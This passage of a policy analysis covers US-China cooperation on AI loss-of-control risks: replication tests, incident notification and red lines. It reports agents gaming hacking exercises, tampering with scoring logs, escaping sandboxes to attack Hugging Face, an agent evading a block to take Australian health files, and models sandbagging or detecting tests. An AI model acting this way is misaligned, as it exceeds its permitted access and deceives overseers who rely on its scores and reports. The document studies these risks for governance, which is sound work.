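The two teams also count differently. The Fudan team counted a model as able to replicate if it succeeded once in ten trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a system must pass four stages in a row and has an independent 60% chance of passing each one. It would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts, but would have roughly a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. One laboratory could report that the system usually fails, while another could use the same data to report that it can replicate.

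The program around the model also affects what an evaluation finds. Fudan's program made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. Pan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found less ability because they had not drawn out what their models could do, but could not confirm this because the companies had not published enough about their programs.

A small change in the task can reverse a result. The Qwen2.5 model that copied itself in nine of Fudan's first ten trials also started copies in 80% of the Shanghai trials, but it never escaped the shutdowns.

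The findings are therefore compatible. The models of 2024 and early 2025 could copy themselves to a machine they had been given access to, but probably could not have found a machine and kept control of it in the real world. Palisade has since shown that newer models can also break into poorly protected machines. Nobody has publicly tested whether the copies could survive for long against defenders searching for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such experiments as evidence about component abilities, which is weaker than evidence that today's systems could cause a full loss of control.

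### Who could run a shared test

The obvious American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It can test the leading closed American models with their usual safeguards switched off, which outside laboratories can rarely do.

China has no exact equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025, presents itself as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, so one of its members would probably have to do the testing. The Shanghai laboratory is the natural choice, because it already tests American and Chinese models side by side. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is another possibility. In February 2026, its researchers published their own set of frontier risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

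Concordia AI, an independent Chinese social enterprise, could bring these bodies together. It carried out the biological and chemical tests for the Shanghai laboratory's first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In November 2026, it and Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, published guidance on open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Brian Tse and Oskar Galeev of Concordia also helped lead work on the Singapore document, so they know many of the people a joint project would need.

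### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models, and the US government has used the results to promote American ones. In CAISI's announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation in the autumn of 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. The evaluation did contain a useful security warning. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. But CAISI also compared prices and counted how often the models echoed Communist Party narratives.

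Later evaluations were similar. The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered censorship and download numbers, and CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. None of these headline findings is about replication. A Chinese official who read them would reasonably expect Washington to use any result Beijing shared as an advertisement.

Some Americans have the opposite complaint. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department argued in Just Security that international experts had scrutinised American models while giving China "a free pass". The same official said that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the findings went unused inside the government. The centre can evidently work fast enough for a joint project, but its political superiors may decide whether anyone sees its findings.

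A better precedent is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). British and American government testers ran one set of tests and published a single account a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable closed models had succeeded in six and seven. The exercise shows that two national bodies can agree on a procedure and a result. A joint test with China would be much harder, because Britain and the United States are allies and were examining a third country's model for cyber abilities alone.

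### A ladder of cooperation

The proposals for working together on loss of control are all technical exchanges. They can be ordered so that each exposes a little more to the other side than the one before.

Exchanging definitions is the least demanding step. Uuk and colleagues say that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The Singapore document's definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. If an agent slipped out of its test environment and its developer stopped it within an hour, this could be a loss of control under the first definition but not the second. Officials could settle the matter with a three-degree scale that Uuk and colleagues describe from earlier work. The degree depends on how much harm a system does and how hard it is to interrupt. Agreeing on a scale would take almost no effort and would also give officials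 shared terms to use in the incident channel.

In the next step, each country runs the same test on its own, and the two compare results. They have to agree on the task and on how to count successes, and each keeps its models in its own country.

In a joint exercise, testers from both countries would work together on the same model, perhaps in Singapore. An open-weight model would suit this best because both sides can already get it. But each side's testers would see how the other side works, and security agencies would worry about who was on the visiting team. Negotiations could also be slow. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, nearly agreed earlier this year to stress-test each other's public models. Rival governments will probably need longer to reach such a deal.

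The top option is a joint scientific assessment, in which a panel from both countries reviews all the evidence and publishes what its members agree and disagree on. Uuk and colleagues offer a workable method. Three people separately scored each study on whether it measured the ability it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. American and Chinese panel members could score the same studies and publish their scores side by side.

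### One replication test in two laboratories

The second rung is the most promising. Suppose, for example, that CAISI wants to compare an unreleased American model with an unreleased Chinese one at the Shanghai laboratory, but neither side will give the other access to its model's parameters.

The two laboratories would first write down the task. A system starts on one sealed-off machine and has to get into a second, copy a model there, start it, and keep it running for a day after the testers switch off the first machine. The laboratories would also set the time limit, the program through which the model acts, and what counts as passing each step. Both could build on Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which the Shanghai laboratory cited in its 2025 report.

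Both laboratories could have the secret model copy a public model instead of itself, as Palisade did with Claude and GPT. The secret parameters would then stay on their owner's servers even if the system did something unexpected.

Next, each laboratory would run the same public model 100 times to check that the two set-ups match. If Shanghai counted 33 successes and CAISI 30, the difference could easily be chance. If CAISI counted only 10, the set-ups would differ somehow, and the testers would have to find out how before going further. Ten trials each, as in the Fudan experiments, would be too few to tell, because three successes against one may be luck.

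Each side would then test its own secret model 100 times and hand over a table showing how many trials passed each step. The table would list refusals separately, since they can change the result a great deal. In Palisade's experiment, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12, which is 33% of the runs it attempted but 15% of all runs.

Washington might learn that the Chinese model usually gets into the second machine but seldom keeps its copy running, without learning anything about how the developer trained the model. It could not be sure that Shanghai had tested its best model or reported the numbers honestly. But the comparison on the public model would still be useful, because each laboratory would find out whether its own test worked.

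### What a score gives away

Critics object that evaluations reveal capabilities. A replication test is partly a hacking test, so a rival that sees a high score learns that the other country has a strong cyber tool. The test itself can also reveal sensitive information, as with biology, and the British institute keeps details of its riskiest tasks secret to prevent misuse.

Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that former officials count it as an advantage of safety talks that they give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Because this argument is public, Beijing may decide to send delegates who say little.

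The objection is weak for public models, because the Shanghai laboratory can already test Claude and CAISI can already test Kimi. It is much stronger for unreleased models. These are the most capable, so a loss of control may well appear in them first, but they are also the models each side most wants to hide. Laboratories could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a model rarely, sometimes or usually passes a step. It still seems wise to begin with public models and extend the comparison once each side has seen how the other behaves.

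### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose. But in a few cases, models detected the test and acted differently. Some could also underperform when told to, and the institute's detection methods were less accurate on a longer, more complex task.

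Those results are from 2025, and the problem has grown. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann described AI behaviour that undermines control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They want tests that still work when the model can detect them.

Sharing a test could make it less reliable, because once many people have its wording, it is likely to end up in training data, and later models may recognise it. Each laboratory could instead write its own secret version, as with the biology tests. Even then, a high score is good evidence that a model can replicate, but a low score may only mean that it did not do so during the test, so no agreement should treat a low score as permission to release a model.

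Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, is one of the better topics for a first exchange between American and Chinese testers. Both have difficulty detecting it, and sharing a detection method would reveal little about how strong either country's models are.

### Findings that nobody acts on

Sceptics can point out that knowing the facts has not made developers more cautious so far. Air and colleagues describe how Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a bad result no longer holds up a release. Over the same period, models became far better at replicating. The companies may have had good reasons, such as judging that other abilities matter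 more, but the measurements did not stop them from relaxing their policies, and governments could ignore a joint finding just as easily.

They could reduce that risk by deciding in advance how to respond to a bad result. For example, if both laboratories found that a model's copies survived for a week on a defended network, the heads of the two delegations to the AI Dialogue could be required to meet within 30 days. This would not commit either side to a ban, but skipping the meeting would be awkward.

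A joint finding would also be harder to dismiss. In September Trump and Chinese state-backed media each called the alarm about AI a ploy to help the other country. Neither accusation would be very convincing if CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory had both obtained the same result.

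## The case for incident notification

A serious AI accident may happen before the two governments agree on shared tests, which could take years. Some experts therefore want them to concentrate on the incident channel they agreed to in September. They see it as the easiest next step because neither country has to give up a weapon, slow down a company or let foreigners into a laboratory. The channel would also make each country less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

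In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, made a detailed case for such a channel after the Beijing summit in May. Their main political worry was that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it had with earlier arrangements. They thought the best protection was for both governments to fear the same accidents, and they saw signs of this. Xi had warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

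So far there is no public sign of such a demand. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Greer kept export controls on chips out of the New York talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue. Beijing still agreed to the channel within a week.

### Is the channel already open?

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in a programme published on 5 October that he understood the channel was already operating. No official in either country has confirmed this. A week earlier, Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the hotline was still a concept. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it.

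Rudd may have heard about informal contacts between officials, or he may have mistaken the agreement for a working channel. Until one of the governments names the offices at each end, it is safer to assume that the channel is not open.

### Who answers, and who decides what is serious?

Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel but are unlikely to run it. They deal mainly with finance and trade, and neither has an obvious office with AI specialists on duty at night. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with technical help from CAISI. The department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges formal notices with Moscow, and CAISI knows the leading developers. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. But the Foreign Ministry may not be in charge, since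 it regularly refers questions about the AI Dialogue to another department.

Karson and Koh want civilian hosts because military contacts are usually among the first to be disrupted in a political dispute. But a civilian office may not hear about military accidents, such as the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with both civilian and military subgroups. They would also adapt the existing defence lines for accidents with military AI in the physical world.

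Which incidents to report is more contentious. According to Stanciuc, the American proposal in New York covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Wang gives examples from American press reports, including leaks of technology, attacks on critical facilities and an AI system that causes damage after escaping control. He also reports that the two sides have not agreed on who decides whether an event is serious enough. He says China insists on reciprocity and fears that a definition written by one side would give that side leverage over the other.

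This is a commentator's reading, and Chinese officials have not publicly described such a dispute. The worry is still reasonable, because a definition written by Washington alone might cover criminals using a Chinese open-weight model but leave out an American agent that misbehaved during a company's test.

The two countries would need a threshold for reporting incidents. Wang cites a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping human control in July. Most did no real damage, and reporting them all would have meant about ten notices a day. Karson and Koh use a much higher threshold, defining an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". This excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming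 less accurate.

### A favour or a duty?

The two sides may also differ over whether notice should be compulsory. Bessent presented the channel as a means of communication, not anything like a treaty. But 玉渊谭天, the commentary account close to CCTV, argued that a verbal promise was not enough and called for rules on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens when a country fails to report.

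Karson and Koh favour a voluntary channel, partly because it is easier to set up. The Trump administration would probably resist anything stricter. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A possible compromise would require both governments to report a short list of very serious events and let each decide whether to report anything else.

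Neither government has published what a notice should contain. METR's list of questions for a full investigation is a useful starting point, though it is too long for an emergency. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list covers which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It therefore makes sense to send one notice with only what the other country needs to protect itself, and a second explaining the cause once investigators know it.

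The receiver should have duties too. At a minimum, its officials could acknowledge the message, check their own networks and report back anything they find. They should also keep the notice confidential, because a government that expects its warnings to be made public will send very few.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

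About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, sealed-off environments meant to contain them. Between 7 and 13 July they used an unauthorised message board. In Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on the exercises within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheats and tried to tamper with its logs. Wang adds that about 700 of them got out onto the internet, attacked Hugging Face and obtained private data there.

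A duty to notify could have begun at several points:

- when the agents started using the message board
- when they entered another company's computers
- when OpenAI had good reason to believe that its own agents were responsible

The message board is too early a point to require notification, because nobody outside OpenAI had been affected yet and Washington would hardly want to report every sandbox failure to Beijing. The entry into Hugging Face should trigger notification, but OpenAI could not report it before knowing about it. The reporting deadline should therefore run from when the company has good reason to believe such an entry has occurred, and the company should not be allowed to wait until it is certain.

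It is unclear when the US government learned of the attack. If it learned only after 13 July, it could not have warned anyone while the agents were still active. The detailed reports came 44 days after that date. Even then, OpenAI had not disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

China had a practical interest in knowing about the incident, because Chinese companies publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face. Within the first day, Chinese officials would have needed to know whether the agents had altered any of those models, which internet addresses they were using, whether any were still running and whether they had reached computers in China. It would also have helped officials to know that the agents were trying to cheat on a test. A Chinese security team that saw only the traffic would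 have seen an American system attacking a major AI platform with hundreds of coordinated programs.

Chinese officials could have protected their networks without knowing how the agents escaped from their sandboxes, which is the most sensitive detail.

### The Australian health-data incident

The second case was smaller but took much longer to come to light. According to CCTV, an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data in June when a security control blocked it. The agent got around the block, entered a data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only during a review in August. It told Australia by email on 10 September and publicly apologised on 28 September.

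EconoTimes names a different system, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and describes the event as part of an internal training and evaluation exercise. The agent may have entered both systems, or one of the reports may name the wrong system. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Australia did not know about the intrusion in time. OpenAI did not know in June either, so a duty to notify that began with discovery would have started in August, when the intrusion was about two months old. A notification deadline cannot make up for a company's failure to monitor its agents, so a good agreement would also expect each country's developers to keep records of their agents' activity and review them promptly.

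The event would probably have met neither proposed threshold. Nobody's life was in danger, and the event did not require a large-scale response. Whether it was a "national security event" depends on how seriously one takes an AI system trying to write to a government server. Since the channel is bilateral, neither Washington nor Beijing would have owed Australia a notice through it.

Although China had no urgent need to know about Australian health statistics, it had good reason to ask whether the same exercise had sent agents to Chinese websites. An agent collecting public health data could easily end up at a Chinese ministry's site. If an American system had evaded a block and taken internal files there, Chinese officials would have seen what looked like espionage. After an incident of this kind, the developer should search for similar intrusions elsewhere, and its government should notify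 the other country of any found there.

### Deadlines at home

A government can pass on a warning only after it has received one, so the channel's speed depends on how soon each country's rules require companies to report incidents to their own authorities.

| Rule | Who reports | Main deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | developers of frontier models, to the state | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
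| New York's RAISE Act | large developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | operators of computer networks, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | November 2025 |

The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they apply to a different kind of event. Network operators must report serious harm to their networks and data, whatever the cause. The two American laws apply instead to the developer of the model. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the company would have an hour to tell the Chinese authorities, while the developer in California might have 15 days to tell the state government.

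Beijing could therefore know about the intrusion long before Washington did, but have no idea what caused it. The first useful message would then be a question from Beijing. A channel limited to notices from the model's home country would have no place for that question, so each side should also be able to ask, "Is this yours?", and expect a reply within hours.

The definitions leave another gap. Under California's law, an incident generally has to cause death or injury or involve a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident might qualify on that ground, but the Australian one probably would not. Even if the Australian incident did qualify, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if the company had found the intrusion on or after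 26 August. The law would also have required OpenAI to report to California but not to Australia.

Under these laws, American companies report to state offices, which would have to alert the federal government before it could alert China. If Bessent promised China a warning within 24 hours, he would need a federal rule or an agreement with the companies to keep his word.

### What older warning systems teach

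During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his messages to Moscow by commercial telegram. He later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The hotline that opened in August 1963 solved this problem. It carried text because a leader speaking by telephone might be misheard or answer too quickly. Operators at both ends tested it every hour.

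The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. American aircraft took off to help the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain their purpose to the Soviets, who could see the aircraft but couldn't tell why they were in the air. An AI incident could easily put China in the same position, since its experts can see an AI agent's intrusion but not what the agent's developers intended.

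In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other immediately of nuclear accidents that could create a risk of war. Ruhl proposes an American–Chinese equivalent for AI. The 1971 agreement also required advance notice of some planned missile launches, and Ruhl would similarly include advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. That would require each side to disclose more than accidents, because it would have to tell the other what it was about to build.

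The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed each other and sometimes collided. It set rules for manoeuvres and signals but did not limit the size of either navy. Naval officers then met every year to review the incidents, out of public view and largely without diplomats. These meetings continued through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. Godek and Elmgren propose the same kind of review after AI incidents. Their model is the maritime talks that the American and Chinese armed forces have held since 1998, and they argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular and the subject is narrow.

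The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the most useful model for the wording of an AI agreement. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention that September, and China and the United States later joined it.

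The convention requires a country to notify others "forthwith" when radioactive material from an accident has crossed, or may cross, a border and could affect another country's safety. The country where the accident happened must report its time, place and nature, provide information about the release, and send updates as the situation develops. It must also answer questions promptly, as far as it reasonably can. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although governments may report them voluntarily.

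These rules resolve several of the questions about the AI channel. The threshold depends on effects in another country, so negotiators need not agree on what "loss of control" means. The country where the accident happens first judges whether it meets the threshold, but an affected country can ask for more information, which would partly meet the Chinese concern about one-sided definitions. The two governments could start by requiring notice for civilian systems and keep it voluntary for military ones. An AI version might require notice when a system "has entered, or may enter, computers in the other country without permission". Under that rule, OpenAI would have known fairly clearly in August what to look for.

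The comparison is limited because a skilled AI agent may leave no trace that the other country can find. Sweden could measure the radiation whether or not Moscow admitted to it, which made silence pointless. The convention also does not penalize a country for staying silent.

### Calls that nobody answered

The strongest evidence against the channel is the record of earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The leaders' hotline dates from 1998, and the two armed forces added their own in 2008. According to Karson and Koh, American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died in the collision. The damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members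 for 11 days.

The military line also failed in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Even a willing officer could not have used the line quickly, because arranging a call takes 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. A fast-moving AI agent could cause damage and disappear in that time.

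A call in the autumn of 2020 was more successful. Chinese commanders feared a surprise American attack, and General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, reportedly used the military line to reassure them, according to Ruhl. China took that call because it wanted the information. In 1999 and 2001 it was angry with the United States and may have stayed silent to show it. In 2023 China was the one being accused, and talking to Austin might have looked like accepting the blame.

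These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a line works best when the receiver is worried and the caller has useful information. A warning about a runaway agent fits this pattern fairly well. Beijing would have a strong reason to read a message containing the addresses of the machines attacking its hospitals, but much less reason to answer an American demand to explain a Chinese agent's behaviour. Karson and Koh would therefore not use the channel for attacks that clearly came from a state. In the first hours, however, nobody may know whether an attack came from a state or a runaway agent.

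Better design can solve part of the problem. The receiving government can use written notices even when its leaders refuse to talk. Duty officers could have standing permission to acknowledge messages and answer technical questions without asking a minister. Regular test messages would keep staff in practice and quickly show if one side had stopped taking part. Beijing could still order its officers not to reply, and an American sender would then not know whether the warning had reached anyone who could act on it.

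At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that a way to communicate across borders about fast-moving incidents would be a meaningful result of the November talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also reports that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, advised beginning with "selective sharing" before negotiating detailed rules. Officials could start with incidents that are already public, such as the Hugging Face break-in. As an exercise, American staff could write the notice they should have sent in July, and Chinese staff could point out what was missing.

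### Could a notice do harm?

Security officials may object that every notice exposes a weakness. If Washington reported that a model had escaped through a flaw in common software, Chinese hackers could use the flaw before American companies fixed it. A notice could also reveal an unreleased model's hacking abilities, and it might show how well American agencies can monitor Chinese networks.

This is a good reason to limit what a notice contains. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, separates sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities from reporting and responding to incidents. Karson and Koh build on these distinctions. The incident channel could carry the effects of an accident and the steps needed to stop it, while vulnerabilities go to the software's makers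 first. Sometimes the two are hard to separate. If an agent is spreading through an unfixed flaw, Chinese hospitals can't defend themselves without knowing roughly where the flaw is.

Companies have their own reasons not to report incidents, since a notice could bring lawsuits or damage their reputation. The governments could promise not to use the notice itself as evidence against the company that supplied it. This promise would encourage reporting, but it should not excuse the company from liability for the accident.

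A false notice is harder to deal with. A government could attack a rival's network and then use the channel to blame a runaway AI agent. It could also report a harmless accident to distract the other side from a real attack. Criminals might forge a message from either government. Encryption and agreed codes can stop most forgeries, but they cannot stop a government from sending a false notice itself.

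The receiver should therefore treat a notice as a claim to check, and keep its defences up while it checks. Some claims are easy to test. If Beijing reported that a Chinese company's agent had escaped and was attacking American water utilities, it should be able to list the machines involved and shut down those in China. American investigators could then see whether the attacks stopped. If a government kept reporting accidents that helped its armed forces, the other government would soon stop believing they were accidents.

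China could tell this kind of lie without a channel too, by blaming a runaway agent at a press conference, as it has already blamed criminals for Volt Typhoon. With a channel, it would at least have to give details early, when they are easier to check against what American investigators can see.

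## The case for joint red lines

Washington and Beijing would use the incident channel only after an AI system had caused trouble. Supporters of red lines want the two governments to decide beforehand what no AI system may do or be used for, and then to write rules that keep systems well short of it. The two governments disagree about regulating AI, but they might still agree on three or four prohibitions, since neither wants a system that spreads itself across the internet or helps a terrorist make a weapon. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the UN in September 2025, describes such prohibitions as the "lowest common denominator" states can agree on. They are also short enough for two presidents to announce. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi had not defined their "minimum guardrails", and a red line would be a natural place to start.

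### What the experts signed

The best-known list came from a private meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines:

- Replication or improvement: no system should have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".
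- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no system should have the ability to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- Deception: no system should have the ability to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

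The statement also proposed ways to enforce the list. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. A country would need to pass an international audit of its rules to access global markets. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, an account of the series, the scientists presented the list the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic.

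Four further statements followed, three of them from the same series.

| Statement | Main request | Some signatories from China | Some signatories from American institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | five red lines | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, the head of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research | Stuart Russell, Dawn Song |
| Venice, September 2024 | developers prove to their own authorities that they respect such lines | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zhipu's chief scientist | Russell, Song, Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
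| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards | Yao, Fu | Russell |
| Global Call, September 2025 | a political agreement by the end of 2026 | Yao, Xue, Zhipu as a company | Russell, Song, OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's security chief |
| London, April 2026 | joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Russell |

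Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. Russell and Song teach at Berkeley. Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, probably has the best access to officials in Beijing. Her nearest American equivalents, who signed only in Venice, include Dan Baer, a former ambassador, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court.

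Chinese companies were involved earlier and more formally than American ones. Nobody from a leading American AI company signed in Beijing, and the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who later backed the Global Call did so as individuals. Zhipu and two research institutes in Beijing signed the call as organisations.

The London declaration moved away from lists of forbidden behaviour. According to Tsinghua University's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration says that people with minimal technical skill will get some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. Its priorities are to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen models' safeguards and improve testing. These are mostly defences, which suggests that the scientists no longer expected prohibitions to come soon enough to be sufficient on their own.

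None of these signatures binds a government, and they don't seem to have restrained the signatories' own companies much. Zhipu's chief executive signed on to the red line on cyberattacks in 2024. Two years later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's strong hacking abilities. Whether GLM-5.3 crosses the line depends on how much of an attack a model must carry out "autonomously" and which losses are "serious", and the Beijing statement defines neither term.

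As of 5 December, governments had not met the Global Call's deadline, and a worldwide agreement looked distant. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). His objection leaves more room for a short list of red lines that he negotiates directly with Xi.

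### From a slogan to a rule

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas of risk came up each time, among them loss of control and help with weapons. Agreeing on specific red lines within those areas is harder. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of the workshops, notes that the specific lines did not have full consensus.

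A red line needs four things before anyone can apply it:

1. a definition of the forbidden behaviour
2. a measurable threshold set below it, so that a warning comes before the harm
3. a test that shows whether a system has reached the threshold
4. an agreed response when it has

Chinese researchers call the threshold a yellow line. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposes that models below the line need only basic testing, while those above it need much stricter safeguards. The first Beijing red line, on replication without approval, shows how much two governments would still have to negotiate at each step, even if both wanted an agreement to work.

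The definition has to settle what counts as approval. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to keep a website running, and the agent starts a second copy of itself when traffic rises. Ordinary cloud software routinely adds copies of a program this way. An American negotiator might regard the engineer's instruction as approval, while a Chinese one might insist that a person approve every copy. The Beijing text also requires human "assistance", so read literally it forbids an approved copy that the system makes without help. And because it covers new systems "of similar or greater abilities", it might not cover a strong model that spreads a weaker one. A narrower version could read: "No AI system may place a working copy of itself, or of another capable model, on a computer where its operator has not authorised one." That wording would avoid some of these problems, but negotiators would still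 have to define "capable".

The yellow line has to be low enough to leave time to react. In the Palisade experiments, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, or about eight percentage points a month. At that rate, if developers need six months to build better safeguards, the yellow line would have to be about 50 points below the red one. With a red line at 80%, the warning would come at 30%. A government that thinks progress will slow down, or that its developers can react in two months, would reasonably want a much smaller gap.

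The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers at the testing stage. If a model tries to replicate itself 300 times and never succeeds, testers can be fairly confident that its true success rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. Washington might accept that. Beijing could answer that a criminal could run the model 10,000 times, and that even a rate of one in a thousand would then give about ten successes. Both sides would be reading the data correctly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong argues that scientists can work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to require, but that it would be naive to expect verification to remove all the politics from technology.

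Commercial interests differ most over how to respond when a model approaches or crosses a line. The framework that the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025 offers a starting point. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it, a model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before its developer continues, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on the model's release or further development. A ban on release would most affect Chinese developers of open-weight models, but it would not cover a model that an American company uses only internally. Many of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep for themselves the models that can greatly speed up AI research. Beijing would therefore have good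 reason to want the rule to cover internal use, although that is much harder for an outsider to see than a release.

### Lines on behaviour and lines on use

Some red lines limit what an AI system can do, and others limit what people may do with one. The ban on replication is a behaviour line and applies mainly to developers, who can test a model before releasing it. The pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is a use line and applies to whoever operates the system, often a government. A single danger may need both. The Global Call lists help with weapons of mass destruction as a behaviour, but a person has to ask for that help. A developer could train the model to refuse, and the law could punish the person who asked.

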